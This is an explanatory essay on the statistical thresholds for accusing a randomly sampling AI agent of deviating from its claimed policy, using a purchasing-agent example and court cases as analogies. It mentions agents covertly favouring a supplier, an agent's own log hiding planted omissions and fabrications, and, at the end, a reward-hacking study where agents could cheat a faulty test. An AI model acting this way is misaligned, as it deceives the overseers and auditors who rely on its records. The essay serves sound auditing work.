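# Evidentiary thresholds for accusing a stochastic AI agent of deviating from its claimed policy

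## What does it mean to accuse an agent that acts at random?

An AI agent is a computer system that uses a trained model to choose actions and then carries them out. After each action, such as placing an order or sending an email, it takes in the result and chooses again. In most current agents, the model is a large language model, a neural network that produces text piece by piece. People who deal with such an agent usually have its operator's claims about how it chooses and a record of what it did. Sometimes the record seems to conflict with the claims, and somebody has to decide whether to accuse the agent of deviating from them.

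Many agents choose partly by chance, which makes it harder to decide whether to accuse one of deviating from its claimed policy. One wrong answer proves that a pocket calculator is faulty, but an agent that behaves exactly as its operator claims will occasionally do something improbable. An agent that has been quietly favouring somebody will also act like an honest one most of the time.

### Policies and sampling

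An agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses its actions. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn from rewards, where a policy gives the probability of every possible action in each situation. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, write it as π(a | h), the probability of action a given the history h, which is everything the agent has observed and done so far. For any one history, the probabilities add up to 1. An agent that always does the same thing in the same situation has a policy that assigns probability 1 to a single action.

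In a language-model agent, these probabilities come from how the model generates text. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) works through a toy example of a customer-support agent handling a refund request. The model gives a raw score to each candidate for the next token (a word or a piece of one), and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In this example each token stands for a whole action, and the probabilities are 0.637 for looking up the order, 0.202 for escalating the case, 0.142 for asking a clarifying question and 0.019 for denying the request. Software called a decoder then picks one. A decoder that always picks the most probable token would look up the order every time, but one that samples at random according to the probabilities would deny the request about once in fifty tries, even when nothing has malfunctioned.

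Real actions take many tokens, and each token drawn changes the odds for the next. The agent's probability for an action is the total probability of all the texts that the surrounding software would parse as that action. These odds also depend on a setting called temperature, and a higher temperature makes them more even. In the toy example, the chance of a denial is 0.001 at temperature 0.5 and 0.079 at temperature 2.

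One reason to sample is that always taking the most likely token can make text repetitive, as Hydari and Iqbal note. Sampling also matters in training, where *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes it as the most basic form of exploration, which lets a model try options other than the one it currently ranks highest. Developers now have less control over sampling than they once had. Google's *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* strongly recommends the default temperature, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* instructs developers to omit the sampling settings altogether, since some values return an error.

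The agent's actions are random only in a limited sense, because the draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, which is a deterministic algorithm. Anyone who could restore the generator's internal state and run the same model on the same input under the same numerical conditions would get the same action again. An outsider can rarely do this with a commercial service. According to Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters*, a little variation remains possible even at temperature 0. Hydari and Iqbal trace some of it to servers that process many customers' requests together, which can change the scores slightly depending on what else is in the batch. It therefore makes sense for someone judging a deployed agent from outside to treat its actions as draws from a probability distribution.

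### What the log fixes

Judging an agent requires a record of what it did, and rules about such records are coming. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow the automatic recording of events. This duty applies from December 2027 for some uses and from August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, according to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) goes further and calls for an agent's decisions and actions, including the plans it rejected, to stay reconstructible and verifiable. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes auditability, which is roughly a system's property of leaving trustworthy evidence behind, from accountability, which means using that evidence to determine whether the agent complied and who is responsible.

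The usual tool is a signed, tamper-evident log. Each entry contains a hash of the previous entry, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in that entry changes, so altering an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. A digital signature ties the entries to the holder of a secret key. If an outside party also keeps a recent fingerprint of the chain, the log's owner cannot rewrite the whole log undetected. These measures are meant to provide nonrepudiation. Keita and Homan (2026) explain in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* that, in the security literature, this means a party cannot later deny having acted.

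Such a log protects the entries it contains but does not reveal actions that were never recorded. Zhao and colleagues cite an experiment with 28 planted omissions and fabrications in the log that an agent's own software kept about itself. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28. The remedy is a second record that the agent does not write, such as the log of a mail gateway that every message must pass through.

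Even a log that is authentic, complete and externally confirmed establishes only what the agent did, not the probabilities from which it drew. Similarly, a film of a die landing on six doesn't show whether the die is fair or loaded.

The operator could also log the probabilities. This would help an honest operator's own engineers, but the numbers would come from the party under suspicion, and a signature shows who wrote a number, not whether it is true. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) uses the older method of replaying a log to find faults, which assumes that a correct machine acts deterministically. A sampling agent does not.

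### Three different charges

It is easy to run together three accusations that need quite different evidence.

One is that the agent did X. If the log is sound, this is a matter of looking it up.

Another accusation is that the agent did X when a rule forbade it. The accuser needs both the rule and the log, but a single log entry can be enough. Zhao and colleagues give an invented case in which a firm states that a person approves every external email. Stated precisely, the rule is that every external email with an attachment needs a permission that names the recipient and the attachment and that a person approved beforehand. On 6 March the agent sends an attachment to a press address. The mail gateway records the delivery, and the permission server's complete log contains no matching permission. That email contradicts the firm's claim, however many others were sent properly, but it doesn't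 show what anyone intended.

Only the remaining accusation, that the agent's actions do not come from its claimed policy, calls for statistics. The claimed policy is the one the agent or its operator says the agent follows, and the actual policy is the one that produces its actions. A deviation is a difference between the two. Even a very unlikely action is not a deviation if it was drawn from the claimed policy.

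(The vocabulary is a trap here. What Zhao and colleagues call a "policy" is a rule of the kind companies write down, about what the agent must and must not do. A policy in the sense used here is a table of probabilities, and an agent can break it without ever doing anything that a rule forbids.)

If the claimed policy gives an action probability 0, the agent should never take it, and one authenticated instance refutes the claim. If the probability is above 0, however small, no single entry in the log is itself a violation, so the accuser has to argue that the actions fit some other policy better than the claimed one.

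A finding of deviation does not imply bad faith. The operator may have taken a bribe or misdescribed the agent by mistake, or a supplier of the underlying model may have updated it overnight. The cause matters a great deal for what should happen next, but in every case the charge is that the agent's actions are not drawn from the stated probabilities.

### How a test decides

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems*, call this problem compliance testing and give automated trading under a risk policy as one example. They formulate it as a statistical test, a rule chosen in advance for turning a record into a decision.

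The test starts from the honest hypothesis, that the agent's actual policy is its claimed policy. Statisticians call this the null hypothesis. The test compares it with an alternative, a stated policy that the agent might be following instead. "Anything other than the claimed policy" is too broad an alternative, because it includes policies whose probabilities are off by a billionth, which no one could detect from a log of realistic length. Gauthier and colleagues make the same point about a related test, where they require the departure to have some minimum size because otherwise the test might never reliably detect it. The accuser therefore has to specify the suspected deviation, or at least give a range of possibilities.

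Given both policies, the accuser can calculate a likelihood ratio for each action in the record. This ratio is the action's probability under the alternative divided by its probability under the claimed policy. A ratio above 1 is evidence of deviation, and a ratio below 1 is evidence of honesty. The threshold is the amount of evidence for deviation at which the accuser makes the accusation.

At any threshold, the decision can be wrong in two ways. A false accusation is a finding of deviation against an agent that follows its claimed policy, and a missed deviation is a failure to accuse an agent that does not. For a given log, a higher threshold means fewer false accusations and more missed deviations. The common practice is to cap the false-accusation rate first, at 5% for example, and then look for the test that detects real deviations soonest within that limit. Staying below the threshold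 does not prove that an agent follows its claimed policy, because the log may be too short to reveal a deviation.

Evidence from separate draws multiplies, which is why logarithms are useful. The probability that an agent takes a 0.9 action 1,000 times running is 0.9 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, a decimal with 45 zeros after the point before the first nonzero digit. Numbers this small are hard to grasp, and computers eventually round them to zero. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the evidence from each action can be added to a running total. With the natural logarithm, the unit is the nat. One nat is a factor of about 2.72, a factor of 10 is about 2.3 nats, and a factor of 100 is about 4.6 nats. A factor of 1, which favours neither side, is 0 nats, and evidence for honesty is negative.

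### The purchasing agent

Suppose a firm's purchasing agent buys the same part from three approved suppliers, A, B and C. In most rounds one offer is plainly best and the agent takes it. When offers tie, the agent chooses at random in a way that keeps most of the business with A but still gives B and C occasional orders. Its operator claims that the probabilities for tied rounds are fixed and that each draw is independent of earlier ones. The arithmetic is the same whether the language model or a few lines of ordinary code makes the draw.

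Someone at the firm suspects that the agent favours C, and has a definite idea of how:

| Supplier | Claimed policy | Suspected policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The situation is the same in every tied round, so if we look only at those rounds, one column of probabilities describes each policy. B's share is the same in both. The suspicion is that four rounds in a hundred go to C when they should go to A. Over 10,000 tied rounds, C would get about 500 orders instead of the roughly 100 it would get under the claimed policy, which could be enough for someone to profit from. The difference hardly shows in any one round, because the agent most probably buys from A under either policy.

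The log records one purchase from C. Nobody disputes that the agent made it, and no rule forbade it, since C is an approved supplier and the claimed policy gives it a 1% chance of being chosen in a tied round. Does the purchase justify accusing the agent of deviating from that policy?

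## Why can one improbable action not prove deviation?

One purchase from C does not justify the accusation. An honest agent would almost certainly have bought from somebody else in that round, but it does not follow that this agent is almost certainly dishonest.

The reasoning would be sound without the word "almost". *On the Logic (plus some history and philosophy) of Statistical Tests* (2018) identifies that version as modus tollens, the rule that a hypothesis is false if it rules out something that has happened. The inference fails if the hypothesis gives the event any chance at all, which is easier to see in a longer log.

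### Long records are always improbable

Suppose the log covers 100 tied rounds, with 90 purchases from A, nine from B and one from C. Those are exactly the totals to expect from an honest agent. Because the draws are independent, the probability of this record, with the purchases in the order in which they happened, is

0.9⁹⁰ × 0.09⁹ × 0.01 ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹⁶

or about one in 3.4 quadrillion. No other record would have looked much better for the agent. The most probable one, 100 purchases from A in a row, has a probability of about one in 38,000. The figure also depends on how finely we describe the record. If we ignore the order and ask only for totals of 90, nine and one, the probability rises to about 5%.

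Improbability alone cannot be a sign of deviation, because every honest agent with a long log also has an improbable record.

Honest agents buy from C in only 1% of tied rounds, but a purchase from C is evidence of deviation only if deviating agents buy from C more often. Suppose the accuser suspects that the agent favours B, choosing A with probability 0.86, B with probability 0.13 and C with probability 0.01. A purchase from C would then be no evidence for or against the suspicion, because it is equally likely under both policies.

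### The law of likelihood

The philosopher Ian Hacking turned this kind of comparison into a general rule, the law of likelihood, in 1965. The statistician Richard Royall later became its best-known defender. Under this law, an observation supports one hypothesis over another if it is more probable under the first, and the likelihood ratio measures how strong that support is.

A thought experiment in Gurevich and Passmore's *Impugning Randomness, Convincingly* (2011) shows why the alternative explanation matters. The wife of a state lottery's president wins the main prize with three of more than 10 million tickets. The president correctly points out that somebody had to win, and that a stranger with three tickets would have had the same tiny chance in a fair draw. But a president who rigged the draw would be much more likely to pick his wife than any particular stranger, so her win is evidence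 of rigging and a stranger's would not be.

In the purchasing example, a purchase from C has probability 0.05 under the suspected policy and 0.01 under the claimed one, so the likelihood ratio is only 5, or 1.6 nats. A purchase from B has a ratio of 1. A purchase from A has a ratio of about 0.96, which is very slight evidence of honesty, and about 35 of them cancel one purchase from C. The 100-round record has more than enough purchases from A to do this, so the whole record is about 12 times as probable under the claimed policy as under the suspected one. The record is therefore evidence that the agent is honest, even though its probability is only one in 3.4 quadrillion.

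A cap on false accusations makes a single round even less useful. Suppose the firm will look at one tied round and wants to accuse an honest agent with probability at most 0.001. It must decide beforehand which supplier choices would lead to an accusation. Accusing only when the agent picks C already gives a false-accusation rate of 0.01, ten times the limit, and accusing it for picking A or B gives a higher rate. The only fixed rule that stays within the limit is never to accuse.

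The firm could get around this by randomising, for instance by accusing the agent with 10% probability whenever it buys from C. This would lower the false-accusation rate to 0.1%, but the firm would catch the suspected deviation only 0.5% of the time. The accusation would also depend partly on a random draw unrelated to the agent's conduct. If the firm relaxed the limit to 1%, it could accuse the agent every time it bought from C, but would still miss the deviation 95% of the time.

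### Objections to the law

Royall himself gave an example that is awkward for the law of likelihood. Somebody shuffles an ordinary-looking deck, turns over the top card and finds the ace of diamonds. The probability of this is 1 if all 52 cards are aces of diamonds, and 1/52 if the deck is normal. The law therefore favours the trick deck by a factor of 52, and whatever card had turned up, it would have favoured a deck made up entirely of that card by the same factor.

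Mayo (2018), in *Error Probing Tools versus Logics of Evidence*, considers this the law's most serious problem. Anyone free to choose the rival hypothesis after seeing the data can find one with better support, even when the original hypothesis is true. She quotes the statistician George Barnard as saying there is always the rival that "things just had to turn out the way they actually did". For the purchasing agent, that rival would be a policy certain to produce exactly the 100 purchases in the log, and its likelihood ratio against the claimed policy would be 3.4 quadrillion.

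Royall accepted that the card is evidence for the trick deck over the normal one. In his view, we remain unconvinced because we thought such a deck very unlikely to begin with. This is a reasonable account of belief, and the base rate of deviation matters for agents too, but it does not protect an honest agent from an accuser who looks only at the ratio. Writing the alternative down before opening the log protects the agent better. With the suspected policy fixed in advance, a single round can't give a ratio above 5, and an honest agent reaches 5 in only one tied round in a hundred.

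Hacking came to reject the law for a different reason. In 1972 he imagined capturing an enemy tank with the serial number 2176, when the numbers start at 1. The law makes 2176 the best-supported guess at the total number of tanks, but he worried more about comparing the strength of evidence across problems. One could devise an ordinary measurement problem with the same likelihood ratio as 2,176 tanks against 3,000, and he saw no reason to call the evidence equally strong in both cases. *Measurement of Statistical Evidence* (2022) accepts the problem and proposes to recalibrate the ratio. An accuser can avoid much of the problem by asking how often an honest agent would produce a ratio that high, an approach Mayo attributes to the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson.

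Royall held that observations "have no valid interpretation as evidence in relation to the single hypothesis", only in relation to two. In a 2014 blog post, *BREAKING THE (Royall) LAW! (of likelihood) (C)*, Mayo replies "so what?", because a comparison alone doesn't tell her whether she has evidence against either hypothesis. Her objection matters here. If the agent secretly favours B in the way described above, the claimed policy and the suspected policy of favouring C are both wrong. The likelihood ratio between them would still tend to favour the claimed policy more strongly as the log grew, so a firm checking only for favouritism towards C would conclude that the agent was honest.

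### How p-values differ

Many scientists would instead use a p-value, which is the probability that an honest agent would produce a result at least as extreme as the one observed. If "extreme" means rare, a purchase from C has a p-value of 0.01. A purchase from B has a p-value of 0.10, because the calculation includes the even rarer purchase from C. A p-value below 0.05 is commonly treated as significant, so the single purchase from C would count against the agent, even though its likelihood ratio is only 5.

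A p-value requires only the claimed policy, but it includes the probabilities of outcomes that did not occur. A likelihood ratio uses only the outcome that did occur but requires a second policy. The two can suggest very different strengths of evidence. Royall considered a new medical treatment that succeeds in nine of 17 trials, when the old one succeeds about 20% of the time. The p-value is about 0.003, which looks like strong evidence that the new treatment is better. Yet the likelihood ratio is only 4 for a success rate of 80% over one of 20%, while it is about 89 for a rate of 50% over one of 20%.

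Mayo does not see this as a fault in the p-value, because the test was meant to show that the success rate is above 20% and nobody should read it as evidence for 80%. Her defence is fair, but it means that an accuser with a small p-value has not yet shown that the agent follows the suspected policy. A p-value of 0.01 also does not mean odds of 100 to 1 against honesty. The blog post *Sunday Bayes* quotes a paper on precise hypotheses in which a p-value of 0.01 corresponds to a factor of at most about 8 in favour of the alternative. That bound depends on which alternatives one allows, because if the alternative is an agent that always buys from C, a single purchase from C gives a ratio of 100.

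### Impossible and nearly impossible actions

Some actions have probability zero under the claimed policy. Many decoders can restrict sampling to the most probable tokens. If every way of writing an order to C required a token that the decoder had excluded, the agent could not buy from C. One authentic purchase from C would then be enough to prove deviation, and the accuser would not need to name an alternative.

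The accuser does have to check that the stated probability of zero is accurate. An operator may have rounded 0.004 down to 0.00 in its documentation, or the decoder may have run without truncation that day. In the second case the claim about the agent is false, but perhaps because someone carelessly changed a setting.

An action with a claimed probability of one in a billion is a harder case. Suppose an agent claims this is its chance of paying an unapproved account in any one round, and that an agent under an outsider's control would do so 1% of the time. A single such payment has a likelihood ratio of 10 million in favor of outside control. If both probabilities are right, this is very strong evidence, even though it comes from one action.

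But the figure has to come from a calculation that rests on assumptions, because nobody has watched the agent for billions of rounds. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the figure is badly wrong and an honest agent actually makes such a payment once in a thousand rounds. Averaged over both possibilities, the probability that an honest agent makes the payment in a given round is about one in 100,000. The ratio then falls from 10 million to 1,000, so most of the apparent strength of the evidence came from confidence in the calculation.

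A British murder trial shows how such a figure can mislead. Sally Clark's two infant sons died in 1996 and 1998. A paediatrician testified that the chance of sudden infant death syndrome in a family like hers was 1 in 8,543, and he squared it to get about 1 in 73 million for two such deaths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) explains that squaring the figure assumes the deaths were independent, although genes or surroundings may predispose a family to them. The jury convicted Clark, and an appeal court later overturned the conviction. Even with a correct figure, the jury would have needed to compare it with the chance that a mother kills both her sons, which is also very small.

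### Choosing the event after seeing the log

So far the firm has looked at one round, but in practice somebody usually scrolls through a long log and reports something odd. An oddity found this way is weaker evidence of deviation, because an honest agent has a 1% chance of buying from C in any particular tied round but a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 such rounds.

Singling out one improbable action also leaves out the evidence for honesty. In the 100-round record, the purchase from C favours deviation by 5 to 1 on its own, but all 100 purchases together favour honesty by about 12 to 1.

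The problem is worse when an auditor searches the log with no particular pattern in mind. The auditor might be struck by a purchase from C just before a holiday, or by four purchases from B in a row. If there are 50 such patterns, all independent and each with a 1% chance of appearing in an honest log, at least one will appear about 40% of the time. The auditor will then report the pattern that appeared, probably with its 1% chance, without mentioning the other 49.

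The simplest remedy is to treat the odd action as a reason for suspicion, write down what the suspicion predicts, and test it on later rounds. This takes time, and sometimes there are no later rounds.

Gurevich and Passmore argue that an event identified afterwards can still count as evidence if its description is independent of the outcome. They compare two results of tossing a fair coin 41 times: a jumble of heads and tails, and 40 heads followed by a tail. Each exact sequence has a probability of about one in 2.2 trillion, but only the second makes us suspect cheating. They attribute this to its description, which is so simple that somebody could naturally have written it down beforehand.

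The number 41 comes from the real case of Nicholas Caputo, a county clerk in New Jersey and a Democrat. He conducted the draws for the top line on the ballot, and the Democrats won 40 out of 41. The chance of at least 40 wins in 41 fair draws is about one in 52 billion. Even before seeing the results, people could suspect that a partisan clerk might favour his own party. The state's Supreme Court suggested changes to the procedure, and Caputo went unpunished.

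Simplicity is hard to measure. A sceptical character in the paper points out that the phrase "all tosses but the last one came up heads" has 41 characters, as many as the jumbled sequence has symbols. The paper responds by measuring complexity in terms suited to each case, but people can still disagree about which terms are suitable. For the purchasing agent, an independent reason to suspect C, such as a family tie between its owner and the operator, would be more persuasive than a neat description that someone found in the log.

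### Does the record look typical?

An accuser with no alternative in mind might check whether the log as a whole looks like what the claimed policy usually produces. In information theory, the surprise of an action is minus the logarithm of its claimed probability, which is about 0.11 nats for A, 2.41 for B and 4.61 for C. Over many actions, an honest agent's average surprise settles near the policy's entropy, which is the expected surprise per action and here equals 0.36 nats. A record is typical if its average is close to that number. A record of 100 purchases from A is atypical, even though it is the most probable record of that length, because its average is only 0.11 nats.

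Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, built a typicality test for models that learn the probabilities of images. Some of these models, trained on pictures of animals and vehicles, had assigned higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to their own training pictures. A search for improbable images would have missed them. The typicality test also flags batches of images whose average surprise is too low, and it detected the mismatch in several of the difficult cases.

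A test of average surprise would eventually catch the suspected purchasing policy too, since that policy raises the average to 0.54 nats. But it would usually miss an agent that buys from A 93.8% of the time, from B 1.2% and from C 5%. C gets five times its proper share, as in the original suspicion, while B loses most of its business. The extra surprise from C almost exactly offsets the missing surprise from B, so the average stays at 0.36 nats. A test set to accuse 5% of honest agents would catch this deviating agent only about 13% of the time, however long the log. Counting the orders that went to C would expose it.

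Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) point out in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that a test based only on the probability of an outcome cannot detect a shift among equally probable outcomes. If the claimed policy gave B and C 5% each, an agent that gave the whole 10% to C would produce outcomes with a claimed probability of 5% exactly as often as an honest agent. They also prove, under mild conditions, that any test of a single observation does no better than chance against some alternatives.

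Other all-purpose tests also miss some deviations. Pearson's chi-squared test compares observed counts with expected ones, and *On the statistical analysis of grouped data* (2024) identifies settings in which it has no power against certain departures even as the data accumulate. *Global Power Functions of Goodness of Fit Tests* (Janssen, 2000) shows that when departures can take endlessly many forms, every test has high power against only a limited family of them. So an accuser who names no alternative still favours some through the choice of test. The physicist Robert Cousins points out in *Lectures on Statistics in Theory* (2018) that without an alternative, one can calculate the false-accusation rate, but the question of which test is best has no answer.

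### Cournot's principle

An older tradition does allow a small probability to count against a hypothesis on its own. Cournot's principle, named after the nineteenth-century philosopher Antoine Augustin Cournot, is that an event with a very small probability will not happen. Bruno (2024), in *Cournot's principle for measure-theoretic probability*, states it in terms of high probability instead, so that an event with a probability close to 1 is nearly certain to occur in a single trial. Jakob Bernoulli had a similar idea in 1713 and wanted magistrates to decide whether a probability of 99/100 or 999/1000 was certain enough.

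One objection to Cournot's principle is that improbable things happen constantly. In a lottery, for example, one ticket has to win. Shafer (2024), in *Modernizing Cournot's Principle*, quotes Persi Diaconis and Brian Skyrms, who call the principle "a remarkably persistent fallacy". The criticism is fair when the principle is stated without qualification, as the 100-round record shows.

Defenders of Cournot's principle, which says that very improbable events do not happen, usually mean something narrower. *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (Shafer and Vovk, 2018) distinguishes a weak form, in which improbable events happen rarely over many trials, from a strong form, in which an improbable event singled out before a single trial will not happen. If that event does happen, the strong form justifies rejecting the hypothesis that made it improbable. Lotteries don't contradict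 the strong form, because a ticket named before the draw rarely wins. In a 2026 article in *ERCIM News*, Shafer goes further and treats a test as a series of imaginary bets against a forecaster, which may be an AI. The tester must place each bet before seeing the outcome.

There is a good argument that accusers need some version of the principle. A policy that gives every action a positive probability is logically consistent with every finite log, so nobody could ever reject it without treating some sufficiently small probability as negligible. Likelihood ratios do not remove this need, because an honest agent could also produce a high ratio by luck.

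The principle can even lead to a conclusion that cannot be reached by comparing two policies alone. Suppose the firm announces that it will reject the claimed policy if the agent buys from C in each of the next five tied rounds, and the agent does. This had a probability of one in 10 billion under the claimed policy and about three in 10 million under the suspected one. The likelihood ratio favours the suspected policy by 3,125 to 1, but a sensible firm would doubt both policies and look for a third, such as one that always buys from C. The original purchase gives no such reason for doubt, because nobody singled out that round beforehand and an honest agent produces a 1% event, on average, once in every 100 tied rounds.

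## How likely is it that an agent is deviating, given a suspicious action?

A purchase from C has a likelihood ratio of 5, but a manager deciding whether to suspend the agent needs to know the probability that the agent is deviating, given that purchase. The manager can't calculate this from the log alone, because it also depends on how common deviation was among such agents to begin with.

Skipping that step leads to the prosecutor's fallacy, which confuses the probability of the action, given that the agent is honest, with the probability that the agent is honest, given the action. An honest agent buys from C in only 1% of tied rounds, but it doesn't follow that an agent that has just done so has a 1% chance of being honest and a 99% chance of deviating.

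In *Interpretation of Statistical Evidence in Criminal Trials*, Thompson and Schumann (1987) report hearing the same reasoning from an experienced prosecutor and illustrate its flaw with an example. If every lawyer owns a briefcase and one in ten people in the general population does, this reasoning implies that a man with a briefcase is 90% likely to be a lawyer. But lawyers are a small minority, so most people with briefcases are not lawyers.

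### Bayes' rule

Assume for now that every agent follows either the claimed policy or the suspected one. Write D for "the agent is deviating", H for "the agent is honest" and E for "the agent buys from C in this tied round". A vertical bar means "given". There are two ways to write the probability that an agent is deviating and also buys from C:

P(D) × P(E | D) = P(E) × P(D | E)

The same holds for honest agents, with H in place of D. Dividing the equation for D by the equation for H cancels P(E) and leaves

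P(D | E) / P(H | E) = [P(E | D) / P(E | H)] × [P(D) / P(H)]

Under Bayes' rule, the odds that the agent is deviating, given the purchase, equal the likelihood ratio times the prior odds. The prior odds come from the base rate, the share of comparable agents that deviate.

If one agent in 1,000 deviates, the odds start at 1 to 999. The purchase from C multiplies them by 5, so they become 5 to 999, and the probability of deviation rises from 0.1% to about 0.5%.

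Counting agents gives the same answer. Of a million agents, 1,000 deviate, and about 50 of those buy from C in a given tied round. The other 999,000 are honest, but 1% of them, or 9,990, also buy from C. Only about 50 of the 10,040 agents that bought from C are deviating.

### The opposite mistake

The purchase is evidence of deviation because it makes deviation about five times as likely as before, even though the agent is probably honest. The agent's operator might argue that the purchase is worthless as evidence because nearly 10,000 honest agents would have done the same thing. Thompson and Schumann call this argument the defence attorney's fallacy.

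This matters once there is other evidence. Suppose the firm learns that C's owner has been paying the operator, and that such payments are 200 times as common when an agent is deviating as when it is honest. With a base rate of one in 1,000, the payments alone would raise the probability of deviation to about 17%. If the payments and the purchase are independent evidence, together they raise it to about 50%.

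### Do people really reason like this?

Thompson and Schumann tested both mistakes on undergraduates. In one experiment, 144 students read about a man in a ski mask who robbed a liquor store. The police had caught a suspect nearby, and an expert testified that his hair was indistinguishable from a hair in the mask. Half the students read that an innocent suspect had only a 2% chance of matching. The others read that 2% of people would match, or about 20,000 people in a city of a million.

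The wording made a large difference. Among the students who read about a 2% chance, 22.2% put the probability of guilt at exactly 98%, as the prosecutor's fallacy would suggest, compared with 4.2% of those who read about the 20,000 people. The second group was more likely to give the match no weight at all (16.7% against 8.3%), but that difference could be due to chance.

In the other experiment, 73 students read about a detective who thought a murder suspect 10% likely to be guilty. The detective then learned that the suspect shared the killer's blood type, which one person in 100 has. The students read a fallacious argument for each side and, after each one, said how much the detective should revise the estimate. After at least one argument, 66% of them answered that the detective should not revise it at all, while only 4% gave an answer that fitted the prosecutor's fallacy. Their average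 estimate of guilt was 28%, whereas Bayes' rule gives 92%.

The classification is crude, because a student can leave an estimate unchanged for many reasons, such as boredom. But the gap between 28% and 92% doesn't depend on the classification, and it suggests that people can underrate statistical evidence as badly as they overrate it. To avoid prompting the prosecutor's fallacy, an auditor would do better to write "about ten in every 1,000 honest agents would have done this" than "there is a 1% chance of this if the agent is honest".

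### What the mistakes cost in court

In Sally Clark's trial, jurors could easily have taken 1 in 73 million, the figure given for two cot deaths, as the probability that she was innocent. *Statement of Professor A. P. Dawid*, prepared for her appeal, showed how little the figure meant by applying the same calculation to murder. Of the 649,489 babies born in England and Wales in 1996, 14 were murdered before their first birthday. Squaring that rate gives about 1 in 2 billion for two murders in a family, so the same logic would rule out murder too.

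Dawid then illustrated the correct comparison with made-up numbers. If two cot deaths happen in one family in 5 million and two murders in one family in 15 million, cot death is three times as likely as murder before considering the medical findings. If those findings are five times as probable under murder, the odds become 5 to 3 in favour of murder, a probability of 62.5%, which proves neither guilt nor innocence.

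The mathematician Ray Hill later produced a better estimate, that about one family in 130,000 suffers two cot deaths, according to Plus, a mathematics magazine. Newswise's *Repeated unexpected infant deaths most likely to be from natural causes* describes a follow-up of families who had already lost a baby unexpectedly, which identified 18 families with two cot deaths and two families with probable double homicides. The jury needed this kind of base rate, although it depends on investigators having classified the deaths correctly.

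The jury convicted Clark by ten votes to two, and it is hard to tell how much the statistic contributed to the verdict. The Court of Appeal quashed the convictions in *R v Clark* (2003), mainly because a pathologist had not disclosed test results suggesting that the second baby might have died of an infection. The judges thought the statistics would probably have been a separate ground for allowing the appeal, according to a case summary from LCCSA, a London solicitors' association. Clark had spent three years in prison. She died within five years of the ruling, according to the Evidence-Based Justice Lab's *Sally Clark*.

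The infection also shows a limit of comparing only two explanations. Dawid said that his odds for cot death against murder applied only if one could exclude other causes. An accuser who compares only "honest" with "favours C" likewise leaves out the possibility that the agent buys from C because a software update went wrong.

The Dutch nurse Lucia de Berk received a life sentence in 2003 for killing or trying to kill patients. In a statistical report for the prosecution, Henk Elffers had put the probability that she was present by chance at so many deaths and resuscitations at one in 342 million. Meester, Collins and colleagues (2008) say in *On the (ab)use of statistics in the legal case* that Elffers did not commit the prosecutor's fallacy, but that the appeal court certainly did while two of them were testifying for the defence.

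The number was also wrong. Elffers had multiplied the separate probabilities for three wards. Meester and colleagues point out that a nurse with an ordinary record on each of 100 wards would look guilty by this method, since a half multiplied by itself 100 times is less than one in 10^24. When they left out the hospital where the suspicion had arisen and combined the remaining wards properly, they got about one in 45.

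In *Elementary Statistics on Trial (the case of Lucia de Berk)*, Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong (2010) used Elffers' data, in which de Berk was present at 14 of 27 incidents. With the wards pooled, the chance of an innocent nurse being present at so many incidents was one in 3.8 million. It rose to one in 49 when they dropped the assumption that all innocent nurses have the same rate of incidents. They had to guess how much nurses differ, so one in 49 is no more final than the other figures, but allowing for innocent differences between nurses raised the probability by a factor of nearly 80,000.

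None of these figures is the probability that de Berk was innocent, which the econometrician Aart de Vos tried to calculate during the public debate about the case. As Meester and colleagues recount, he started from a prior probability of guilt of one in 100,000 and multiplied the odds by ratios for her shifts, the toxicology, her diary and her failure to confess. He got a probability of guilt of about 90%, which he considered too low to convict. Meester and colleagues thought his inputs could hardly be justified, and the answer is sensitive to them. Starting from one in a million would have given about 47%.

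A court acquitted de Berk in 2010, after doubts about the statistics and new medical evidence had led to a retrial. *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (Green, Gill and colleagues, 2022), a Royal Statistical Society report on medical staff suspected of killing patients, discusses her case and puts the prior odds that any particular practitioner is a serial killer at around one in millions. Chance could therefore be the more probable explanation for a cluster of deaths even if the cluster were a million times as probable under murder as under chance. With prior odds of 1 to 5 million, for example, such a cluster would raise the odds of murder to 1 to 5.

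Green and colleagues still see some value in such clusters. The English doctor Harold Shipman came under suspicion when colleagues noticed that an unusual number of his patients were dying, but an early police inquiry found too little to charge him. The case became overwhelming when the police found altered wills and falsified medical records. If investigators look hard for such evidence and find none, that counts in the suspect's favour. The report also recommends using professional statisticians, explaining p-values properly and keeping forensic experts unaware of facts they don't need. For an agent, the last of these could mean asking an engineer to classify odd purchases without saying which agent made them.

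### Where could a base rate for AI agents come from?

Nurses who murder patients are rare, and decades of criminal cases help us estimate how rare, but AI agents have no comparable record. To estimate how many of its agents are deviating, a firm could thoroughly investigate a random sample, checking their settings and code as well as their logs. Investigating only agents that already looked suspicious would probably give too high a figure for agents in general. Dividing the number of known scandals by the number of agents in use would give too low a figure, because it would leave out deviations that nobody noticed.

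Experiments are another possible source. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so a correct program would fail it. An agent could pass that test only by cheating, which the instructions forbade, for instance by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected. An honest agent could submit the correct program anyway or report the fault.

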